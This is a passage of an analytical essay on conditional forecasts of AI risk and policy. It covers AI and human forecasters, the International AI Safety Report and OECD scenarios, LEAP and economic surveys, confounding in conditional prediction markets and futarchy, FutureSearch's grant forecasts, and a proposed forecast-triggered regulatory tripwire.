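Murray and colleagues tried to get around the shortage of experts by using language models to simulate them. They built nine models of cyberattacks, each combining the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage done. Nine human experts gave two rounds of estimates for only one of these models, with a discussion in between, while the simulated experts could supply estimates for all nine models. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

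These forecasts are conditional on AI's score on a set of hacking tasks. The simulated experts' probabilities of success were close to the human experts'. The two groups disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers. The simulated experts often expected AI to add much less risk than the human experts did, and the gap between the two groups' estimates of total risk widened as the tasks got harder.

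The simulated experts also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. This could mislead a company deciding on safeguards, since a narrow range looks well informed even when it comes from asking similar models the same question many times. Nobody knows whether the human or simulated experts were more accurate, because the forecasts describe attacks that haven't happened. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now. Their method is more useful for finding which assumptions most affect a risk estimate, so the few available experts can focus on those.

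### AI forecasters

A more ambitious remedy is to replace the panel with an AI system that has its own forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, put the best system at 68.8 and the superforecasters at 68.9 on the benchmark's index. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always said 50 percent would score 50. A forecaster who gave 68.9 percent to every event that happened and 31.1 percent to every event that didn't would score 68.9, so both the best system and the superforecasters are far from perfect.

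Metaculus compares humans and AI systems more directly, by having them answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, because a gap at least that large would turn up about 93 percent of the time if the two teams were equal. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

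Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises several objections to the ForecastBench result. The human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although they do better in teams. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment for the difference in questions becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but its criticism of the old human baseline is correct. That criticism doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, which used current human forecasts.

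Good Judgment's complaint about copying matters more for policy. In earlier research, one AI model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had access to. A system that copies prices can do well on questions that already have a busy market, but there will rarely be a price to copy when a ministry asks what would happen under a law it hasn't yet proposed.

The questions are another reason for caution. Typical examples in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Success on these is good evidence that an AI system can find information and weigh it sensibly, but weaker evidence that it can forecast questions with few precedents and no answer until 2030.

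AI forecasters remove much of the demand on experts' time that keeps panels small. Someone can ask a system about 50 safeguards without taking up more of a virologist's time. But using more AI forecasters isn't necessarily better. In Wilson's comparison, choosing good bots mattered more than including many. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the best ten, trailing the professionals by about 12 points per question.

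Using AI systems as forecasters doesn't settle the argument about priors. They were among the forecasters who gave a Millennium problem a 5 percent chance in 2026, so replacing superforecasters with them wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks superforecasters underrate AI. A critic of the AI safety community might also suspect that a model reflects its developer's assumptions. An official could at least ask for the likelihood ratio separately and apply it to her own prior.

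AI's success on ordinary questions also may not extend to conditional ones. Alexander, writing in November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. They seemed not to fully understand the concept. The specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test that should measure this better within a few months.

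The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to study causal effects. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs, which is impossible with a real law. They could then test whether an AI system can separate the effect of a choice from the circumstances that led to it. Failure would be a strong reason not to rely on the system to forecast the effects of AI regulation, though success wouldn't prove that it can.

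Harford points out that decision makers who rely on a machine's forecasts, even accurate ones, miss what they would learn by working through a forecast themselves. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. If a minister's advisers distrust a panel's priors, they can write down their own starting probabilities and what evidence would change them. They can then see exactly where they disagree with the panel, whether its members are people or machines.

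## Scenario forecasts in official reports, 2025 to 2026

Few ministers or advisers will work through a panel's forecasts themselves. They are more likely to see them in an official document, such as the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), published in February 2026. World leaders at a 2023 summit in Britain asked for the series to give governments a common scientific basis for decisions about AI. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise the writers.

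### Forecasts in the International AI Safety Report

In his foreword, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the work, explains that the writers used new research "to present more specific scenarios and forecasts". The research came from the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Most of it appears in a section on what AI may be able to do by 2030:

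| Forecast | Type | What the writers use it for |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance that AI scores 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030 | Baseline | To argue that problem-solving will keep improving |
| AI uses 7.4% of US electricity at the end of 2030 | Baseline (median) | To show the scale of AI's demand for energy |
| A 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) chance that AI progress speeds up threefold | Baseline | To show disagreement |
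| An 18% chance of the same, if AI beats human researchers at month-long projects | Conditional | To show that the answer depends on what AI can do |
| Four scenarios for 2030 | No probabilities | To show the range of possible futures |

The baseline forecasts of maths scores support a modest conclusion about AI's abilities. The conditional forecast, which comes from the pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the institute, only illustrates uncertainty. It appears under a heading stating that the effect of automated research on AI progress is unclear. Bengio and colleagues write that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%", but only the superforecasters' estimates did, while the experts' median barely moved. The passage omits this difference and how small the two groups were. An adviser reading it could easily think that the condition worried everyone.

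The report also leaves out a conditional forecast that seems more useful to a government. Its section on biological weapons reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. The institute had already published a forecast of the risk of an epidemic if AI matched a top team of virologists on such a test, but the section gives no probability of an epidemic.

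The report "does not make specific policy recommendations", so it can't be expected to use a forecast to argue for a law. The closest its section on 2030 comes is calling "contingency planning across multiple scenarios essential". This advice about planning would be sensible under almost any set of probabilities.

### The OECD's four scenarios

The scenarios come from Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper. Bengio and colleagues summarise them and add a historical comparison for each:

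| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but makes mistakes and needs a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined tasks | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
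| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, but mostly lags behind them at physical ones | DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues based the scenarios on published research, past trends and interviews with nine experts. They scored AI's abilities in each scenario on nine scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In the fourth scenario, AI scores 5 on every scale except physical manipulation and robotic intelligence, where it scores 4.

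They write that because the future of AI is so uncertain, "probabilities are not assigned to the different scenarios". They also asked the experts what to expect by 2030. The answers matched the two middle scenarios, but the experts had little confidence in their predictions and all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

This is reasonable for finding policies that would work well in all four futures, but less helpful when preparing for a scenario costs money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a labour ministry could spend $1 billion now on a system for paying benefits to millions of extra claimants. The system would save $5 billion if AI progress accelerates and nothing otherwise. The ministry should buy it if the chance of acceleration is above 20 percent. Hobbs and colleagues call a scenario plausible when the evidence isn't strong enough to rule it out, so the term could apply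 to a scenario with a 5 percent chance or a 40 percent chance.

Probabilities would also make the scenarios easier to update. The analysis uses information up to October 2025, and in the first scenario AI stays at about the level it had reached by then. An AI system has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, so progress can now stall only at a higher level. An official who had given the first scenario a 20 percent chance could move most of that to the other three, while one who knew only that all four were plausible would have to start again.

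Seven of the nine experts the OECD interviewed also worked on the Safety Report (Bengio and six senior advisers), so officials shouldn't treat the two documents as independent opinions.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Forecasters have given probabilities for similar scenarios in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to help create the panel. The institute planned to survey more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month for three years. Each survey wave has its own theme, such as robotics or geopolitics. The eighth wave was the first in which panellists updated an answer from the first wave, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Repeating questions will let officials see whether expert opinion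 is changing.

The panel is also the source of the Safety Report's forecasts on maths and electricity. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the panel's early waves, reports that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That happened in less than a year, which is a reason to suspect that the panel expected slower progress than has occurred, though one early success doesn't prove that 60 percent was too low.

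Many of the panel's questions ask for one forecast if AI progress is slow and another if it is rapid. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a separate study involving the institute, describe three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030:

- *Slow.* AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
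- *Moderate.* AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all five-day software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can.
- *Rapid.* AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract for it.

These scenarios describe what AI is able to do, and forecasters could still expect laws or habits to delay its use. Progress doesn't stall completely in any of the three, so officials can't simply apply the forecasters' probabilities to the OECD's four scenarios.

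#### Major risks

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about major risks, including the cybercrime losses that experts expected to be higher if AI progress was rapid. It also asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
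|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about 30 percent of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow-progress scenario and 67 percent in the rapid-progress scenario.

Experts also forecast how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Their unconditional forecast was about two, the same number as now. They saw a roughly 25 percent chance of at least two more if AI progress is rapid.

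The survey also included a smaller kind of disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50 percent chance that it would happen by 2035, *if* it happens. A hurried reader could mistake this for an even chance of disaster by 2035. If the condition means that the event happens by 2050, the experts' medians imply

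0.62 × 50% = 31%.

In this wave, experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that by 2030 the US, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. An official in one of these governments should treat this forecast differently from the wave's other forecasts, because her own decision could determine the outcome.

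### Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3 percent of the experts they contacted finished it. The researchers therefore gave some economists' answers more weight to make the group resemble everyone they had invited. The weighting corrects for differences in experience and location, but not for a greater interest in AI among those who agreed to take part.

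The economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance on average, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. That last figure would tell the labour ministry in the earlier example not to buy its benefits system. These were their median forecasts for the US economy:

| Measure | 2030 | 2030, rapid progress | 2050 | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
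| Share of adults in the labour force | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

A single baseline can hide a lot of variation between scenarios. The economists expected AI to use 2.3 percent of US electricity in 2030 with slow progress, 4.9 percent with moderate progress and 7.4 percent with rapid progress. Weighting these by the chance of each scenario gives

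0.39 × 2.3% + 0.47 × 4.9% + 0.14 × 7.4% ≈ 4.2%,

close to their actual baseline of 4.0 percent. LEAP's baseline in the Safety Report is 7.4 percent, the same as the economists' forecast for rapid progress. A grid operator who had read only one of these documents might plan for nearly twice as much demand from AI as one who had read only the other.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so knowing the pace of progress wouldn't settle the disagreement about growth either. Even assuming rapid progress, the economists' typical range for annual growth around 2050 was 1 to 7 percent.

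The study's most quotable estimate is that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs. Karger and colleagues reached it by comparing the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 under rapid progress (55.0 percent) and slow progress (59.2 percent). The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which they rounded down. They warn in a footnote that the two worlds probably differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the causal effect of AI. For example, rapid progress may be more likely in a world with high investment and no major war, both of which would affect employment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, attributes the loss of 10 million jobs to AI without this warning.

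### Planning for a scenario and choosing a policy

Forecasts like these help officials to plan for things they can't control. A finance ministry, for example, could use them to test its tax system. The institute calculates that the US economy in 2050 would be worth $54.7 trillion with rapid progress, against $43.7 trillion in the baseline, or 25 percent more. But the economists also expected workers to receive only 45 percent of that income, against 50 percent in the baseline. Total pay would then be

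0.45 × $54.7 trillion ≈ $24.6 trillion, against 0.50 × $43.7 trillion ≈ $21.9 trillion.

In the rapid scenario, pay would be only 13 percent higher, while all other income would be 38 percent higher. A government that relied on taxing wages would therefore leave much of the gain untaxed. Officials could prepare for this now and watch for signs that it was happening.

The forecasts don't show which tax to adopt. Forecasters who imagine rapid progress also have to imagine how governments would respond, so each forecast already reflects a mix of the policies they think likely. Comparing the slow and rapid forecasts shows how much the scenario matters, but ministries can't choose the scenario. To compare policies, officials need forecasts that keep the scenario the same and change only the policy, such as P(outcome | rapid progress, policy) and P(outcome | rapid progress, no policy).

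Karger and colleagues asked for something close to this. Participants estimated how much each of six policies would change growth and the size of the labour force, both assuming rapid progress and unconditionally. They had to consider each policy in isolation and ignore the circumstances that might lead a government to adopt it. Without that instruction, forecasters might have counted job losses as an effect of a universal basic income, because a government is more likely to introduce one after many people have lost their jobs.

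If AI progress was rapid, the economists expected a retraining programme to add 0.2 percentage points to growth in 2030 and raise the share of adults in the labour force by 1 point, or about 2.8 million people. They expected a universal basic income to reduce that share by 2 points. About 72 percent of the economists supported retraining and 37 percent supported a basic income.

These are the study's most useful forecasts for choosing a policy, but they leave much of the choice open. A basic income is mainly meant to protect people from poverty, and a minister who cares most about that may accept a smaller labour force. She would need to know each policy's cost and have a forecast of poverty under it. She should also separate the economists' support for a policy from their forecasts of its effects, because their support depends partly on their values.

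### Who has received, cited or used them

The clearest contact with a legislature's staff was a seminar at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress. Karger and colleagues thank people who attended for their feedback on the project. This puts the study at "received" on the scale of use, based on the researchers' own account. The CBO is not publicly known to have cited the forecasts or changed a projection because of them.

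The CBO expects about 62.2 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050. The economists forecast a share 3 percentage points lower even if AI progress is slow, so most of their disagreement with the CBO is probably about something other than AI. Adopting their forecasts would therefore probably mean changing more than assumptions about AI.

The House Budget Committee (2024) commissioned the Congressional Budget Office's first report on AI, which the committee described as a "qualitative analysis". The report, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, describes how AI could affect the budget but calls the direction, size and timing of the effects uncertain. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the office, told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with what AI would do to taxes and spending. He had just co-written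 *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), which models four scenarios, from broad gains in productivity to major and permanent job losses.

The Safety Report cited forecasts and reached many more governments, but it was written by independent scientists with no power over policy. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords, and neither mentioned a forecast. For governments, this case also counts only as "received". Delegations from nine countries commented on a draft of the OECD's scenarios, but the scenarios don't count as conditional forecasts because they give no probabilities.

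The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) worked with Britain's technology department and the AI Security Institute on *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, which describes five possible futures. GO-Science wants officials across government to use them as a "shared baseline" for testing policies, and stresses that they "are not predictions". The scenarios would be a good starting point for conditional forecasts, because departments could ask a panel how each of their options would turn out in the same five futures. No department is publicly known to have done this, and no law, budget or ministerial decision is known to rest on forecasts from LEAP or the economic study.

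## Why a conditional price is hard to act on, 2026

If a department asked forecasters how likely some harm would be with and without a new AI law, it could receive two accurate probabilities and still misjudge the law's effect. The forecast with the law applies to the circumstances in which the law is likely to pass, which may already be unusually dangerous.

### A useful law that looks harmful

Take an invented case in which there is a 20 percent chance of widespread alarm about AI, perhaps after a series of accidents. The legislature is much more likely to pass a safety law if there is alarm. Alarm also tends to be justified, so the chance of serious harm is higher too. The law cuts that chance by 40 percent in both situations:

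| | Chance of this situation | Chance the law passes | Harm without the law | Harm with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 20% | 80% | 10% | 6% |
| No alarm | 80% | 10% | 2% | 1.2% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the chance of each combination:

- alarm and the law passes: 0.20 × 0.80 = 16%
- alarm and the law fails: 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%
- no alarm and the law passes: 0.80 × 0.10 = 8%
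- no alarm and the law fails: 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

The law passes in 16 + 8 = 24 percent of cases, and two thirds of those involve alarm. A forecaster who assumes that it passes should therefore say

P(harm | law) = 16/24 × 6% + 8/24 × 1.2% = 4.4%.

The law fails in the other 76 percent of cases, which rarely involve alarm:

P(harm | no law) = 4/76 × 10% + 72/76 × 2% ≈ 2.4%.

A minister who saw only these two numbers would think that the law nearly doubled the risk. To find its causal effect, she has to keep the chance of alarm at 20 percent whether or not the law passes:

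- with the law: 0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 1.2% = 2.16%
- without it: 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.6%

The law lowers the risk by 1.44 percentage points, or 40 percent. The forecasters answered their question correctly, but the minister needed to ask a different one, so finding better forecasters wouldn't help.

People who study prediction markets have known for years that a conditional price may not measure the effect of a decision. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an essay from 2015, describes a hypothetical election in which the choice between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush makes no difference to the risk of a nuclear attack. The probability of an attack is still one third if Clinton wins and a quarter if Bush does. A real market in 2022 implied an 18 percent chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4 percent if it didn't. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does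 not imply causation*, thought the traders were probably worried that a no-fly zone would lead to fighting between NATO and Russia. But they could also have reasoned that only aggressive leaders would declare one, and that such leaders would take other risks.

### Can better timing fix it?

Hanson, who proposed using conditional markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy, thinks the problem is avoidable. His *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* argues that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and someone then uses that information to decide. In the invented case, the forecasters answer before they know whether there will be alarm. If they answered just before the vote, they would know. They would then say 6 percent with the law and 10 percent without it if there was alarm, or 1.2 and 2 percent if there wasn't, and either pair would show the law's effect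 correctly.

He also wants the market's traders to include people who know what the decision maker knows. That might suit a company board better than a government. A minister may decide based on secret evidence about an AI system, and officials who bet on their own policies would have a conflict of interest.

Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, doubts that the problem goes away even when everyone agrees to obey the market. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59 percent likely) or always lands tails (41 percent). People trade contracts that pay $1 for heads, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, and everyone who traded on the other coin gets a refund. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser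 will flip it and she will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A and she will get her money back.

A user of Manifold, a play-money prediction site, ran this as a real market, with the truth about coin B to be revealed a day before trading closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed coin B to about 90 percent. If the coins were AI safeguards, the market would have ranked an untested one that might be useless above one that was slightly more likely to work.

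Hanson accepts that the prices in this example are badly biased, but points out that the news about coin B came after the price was set and before the decision. He is right that trading at the last moment would remove that bias, but this would be hard to arrange for AI policy because a law takes months or years to pass, and new models and incidents keep appearing in the meantime. Officials also need the forecast while they are drafting the law, long before the vote.

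### Randomising, controlling and asking directly

A more reliable remedy is a lottery, like the one that keeps experts honest about which developer to hire. In Dynomight's version, the decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. On a 20, she decides by coin toss and the bets count. On any other number, everyone gets a refund and she decides as she likes. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on alarm, traders in the invented case would arrive at the correct 2.16 and 3.6 percent. But a legislature is no more likely to accept this lottery than the one for hiring a developer.

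Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, suggests a cheaper way, which is to reject at random about 5 percent of the proposals that would otherwise have gone through. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal. One of his readers asked whether the market would also have to be conditional on the *random* rejection, and the invented case shows that it would. When the legislature wants to pass the law, there is alarm two thirds of the time, so a random rejection would leave a risk of

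2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 2% ≈ 7.3%.

The risk with the law is 4.4 percent, which is 40 percent lower than the risk after a random rejection, and this comparison correctly measures the law's effect. But a random rejection would happen only 1.2 percent of the time. If the market combined those cases with all the others without a law, the no-law price would rise only from 2.4 to 2.5 percent, and the law would still look harmful.

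An organiser who knows that alarm is the problem could run separate markets for the law with and without alarm. This would work in the invented case, but a real organiser wouldn't know everything that affects both the law and the harm. Controlling for the wrong thing can also hide a real effect. If the law prevents accidents, for example, it may also prevent alarm, and comparing only cases with the same amount of alarm would leave out that benefit.

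A panel's organisers can avoid much of this by asking forecasters directly about a policy's effect, as the study of AI's economic effects did for retraining and a basic income. But traders in a conditional market have to consider the circumstances in which a government would adopt the policy, because the market pays them according to what actually happens.

### Refunds, interest and missing reasons

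Even an official who wants the ordinary conditional probability may not get it from a market price. Traders have less incentive to correct a wrong price when their trades may be refunded, and a long wait can remove that incentive altogether.

Suppose a contract pays $1 in five years if some outcome happens, with a refund if a law doesn't pass. The law has a 24 percent chance of passing, and the operator holds the money for the full five years without paying interest. The price is 50 cents, but a trader is sure that it should be 60. Her expected profit is

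0.24 × (60 − 50) = 2.4 cents.

If a trader put 50 cents in a savings account at 4 percent a year instead of buying the contract, she would earn 10.8 cents over five years. She would do better with the account unless she thought the right price was above 95 cents. A trader who thought the price was too high would also do better with the account unless he thought the right price was below 5 cents. A price of 50 cents is therefore compatible with any probability between 5 and 95 percent.

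Prices for rare disasters can also stay too high because traders gain little by correcting them. If a contract costs 4.4 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 2.4, she has to put up 95.6 cents to bet against it, for an expected gain of about half a cent. An alarming price could therefore stay too high for years. If the disaster is human extinction, nobody who bet on it could collect the winnings.

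Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* says that few people trade on long-term questions about AI partly because they forgo the interest their money could earn elsewhere. It calls on AI companies and donors to pay traders who make these markets easier to trade in. Enough money could attract more traders, but it wouldn't turn a conditional probability into a causal effect. The employment and wage contracts the article proposes are also baseline forecasts rather than conditional ones.

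The big commercial platforms have little incentive to host conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that many important questions are conditional, distant or hard to settle, while sports betting is far more lucrative. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) counted dozens of AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $25 million in total trading, and judged them too poor to help a policymaker choose an AI regulation. Some were about which company would have the best AI that week, as ranked by user votes on a website. The author runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he benefits if people give up on markets. His criticism of the weekly questions still seems reasonable, since regulators don't make decisions on that timescale.

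Market prices come without explanations, so a minister who saw prices of 4.4 cents with the law and 2.4 cents without it could not tell that alarm accounted for the difference. Officials who already hesitate to send a minister a single unexplained percentage would have even more trouble with two prices whose obvious interpretation is wrong.

### Has anyone acted on one?

No public source shows a funder or official citing a conditional market price in a decision about AI. More broadly, a former Metaculus employee writes in Asterisk that the people who might use Metaculus's conditional questions haven't adopted them.

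The nearest case comes from MARS, a programme in Cambridge, England, that trains people in AI safety research. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* announced that the organisers would draft several research projects, let people bet on how well each would do if selected, and choose the projects with the best predictions. They believed this would be the first public use of futarchy to pick research projects. They commissioned forecasts for their own decision, which is the first step on the scale of use, but the announcement only describes a plan, so it can't show that a price changed their choice. Their design also resembles the two coins, because traders who expect a refund if a project looks weak when betting ends have a reason to bid too much for the projects whose quality is most uncertain.

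*AI Risk and Policy Forecasts*, from Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (which campaigns on risks from AI), reports forecasts from a workshop with about 20 participants. On average, five or six of them answered each question, and the paper warns readers not to treat the numbers as fully authoritative.

### FutureSearch's decision forecasts

In 2026 FutureSearch tried to get causal answers from an AI forecaster by changing the question. Its *Introducing Decision Forecasts* starts with an example of what goes wrong otherwise. The company asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for the chance that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. The forecast was 62 percent if the US legislated a pause in frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and 8 percent if it didn't.

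Claude's written reasoning put the chance of a pause at only 1.5 percent, and said that Congress and the president would agree to one so quickly only after a severe shock. The shock would probably have done much of the damage, so the forecast doesn't mean that a pause would make a disaster nearly eight times as likely. This is the same problem as with the invented law, but with a more extreme form of alarm. FutureSearch could diagnose it because Claude gave its reasons.

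FutureSearch instead gives the forecaster a list of options, such as donating nothing, $100 or $1,000. It tells the forecaster to imagine advising the decision maker in person, shortly before the choice, and to forecast the outcome separately under each option. Each forecast includes other people's reactions. A public grant, for example, might encourage other funders to contribute or persuade them that the project no longer needs their money. The user can change these assumptions, so someone planning an anonymous gift can tell the forecaster to leave out its value as a public endorsement.

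According to FutureSearch, its method works when one known person is making the decision, that person supplies the relevant facts and will decide soon, and the decision is hard to reverse. A legislative pause doesn't fit, because hundreds of politicians would have to agree to it and could later repeal it. FutureSearch admits that it hasn't fixed its own example. Its documentation, *Forecast a Decision*, is less careful and recommends the method whenever the condition is someone's decision, including a government's or regulator's. An official would be wiser to follow the four criteria, though most AI laws would not meet them.

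The main evidence that the method works is that FutureSearch finds its explanations sensible. AI forecasters generally do well on ordinary questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a Metaculus finding that specialised systems such as FutureSearch's have an advantage equal to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. These results are a good reason to trust FutureSearch's baseline forecasts, but much weaker evidence that its system can tell what a decision would change.

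### Forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals

Grants fit the four conditions better than laws do. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* applied the method to 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money at the end of July 2026. For each proposal, it forecast what would happen if a donor gave nothing, part of the remaining amount or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57. Open Philanthropy's grant investigators had predicted only what would happen if they made a grant, so forecasting what would happen if a donor gave nothing adds important information that their predictions lacked.

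The outcome was whether some outside person or organisation would do something costly, and on the public record, that relied on the project's new work by the end of 2028. FutureSearch defined this differently for each proposal. These are five of them:

| Organisation and outcome | No donation | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians outside the US back its campaign | 39% | 54% ($250,000) | 70% ($1 million) |
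| GPAI Policy Lab: an outside body uses or cites its work on proving how AI was trained | 11% | 16% ($250,000) | 27% ($2.47 million) |
| Transluce: two AI companies or government institutes report using its tools in official tests | 21% | 25% ($500,000) | 31% ($1.96 million) |
| PauseAI US: ten members of Congress sign its letter | 7% | 10% ($100,000) | 15% ($450,000) |
| Tarbell Center: two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | 78% | 79% ($50,000) | 81% ($171,000) |

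Across all 18, the average forecast chance of success was 33 percent with no donation and 47 percent with full funding. A donor can learn more from this gain than from the chance of success itself. The Tarbell Center was the most likely to succeed, but it probably would succeed without the donation. The research group Timaeus also gained only 3 points. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* explains that Timaeus had merged into a large new nonprofit, so another grant would make little difference.

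ControlAI's first $250,000 buys 15 points, at about $17,000 each. The remaining $750,000 buys 16 more, at about $47,000 each. On these forecasts, a donor with $1 million might do better to give ControlAI $250,000 and look for another project for the rest, provided she thinks the two outcomes are about equally valuable. FutureSearch warns that they may not be. Signatures on a campaign statement and official tests of AI systems are hard to compare, and neither is a reduction in the risk from AI.

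FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same instructions. The chances of success with no donation were:

| | FutureSearch | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 39% | 55% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | 11% | 28% |
| Transluce | 21% | 25% |

Claude relied on ControlAI's own count of its supporters, which seems to have been too high, but it found favourable evidence about the GPAI Policy Lab that FutureSearch had missed, including the chief executive's place on an EU panel of scientific advisers. Two of the three gaps between the systems exceed 14 points, the average gain from full funding. Errors in the starting figure may partly cancel when a donor looks only at the gain, but nobody has shown that they do.

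### How far the grant forecasts can be checked

At most one of each proposal's three forecasts can be scored at the end of 2028, because the proposal will have succeeded or failed with whatever money it received. If nobody uses the tool to make a donation, the one scored will be the forecast for no donation, which already allows for gifts from other funders. The results could show that FutureSearch is good at predicting which projects will succeed, but not that it is right about how money affects their chances.

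A direct test would choose at random which proposals to fund. If the true success rates were 33 percent without the money and 47 percent with it, an experiment would need roughly 180 proposals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That is 20 times as many proposals as FutureSearch studied. A group of large funders could run such an experiment together over several years by drawing lots among applications they consider borderline.

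Neither FutureSearch nor any other public source names a donor who requested these forecasts or gave money because of them. FutureSearch chose the proposals itself and gave the forecaster no facts about any particular donor, although its method depends on the decision maker supplying such facts. The case therefore ranks below "commissioned" on the scale of use.

### Abaluck's tripwire for regulators

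In June 2026, the economist Jason Abaluck proposed in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that forecasts should trigger regulation automatically. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasters with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. The forecasters would repeatedly estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company went ahead with its plans. If the risk crossed a set level, that company would have to stop developing frontier models while people carried out an audit. It could start again once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

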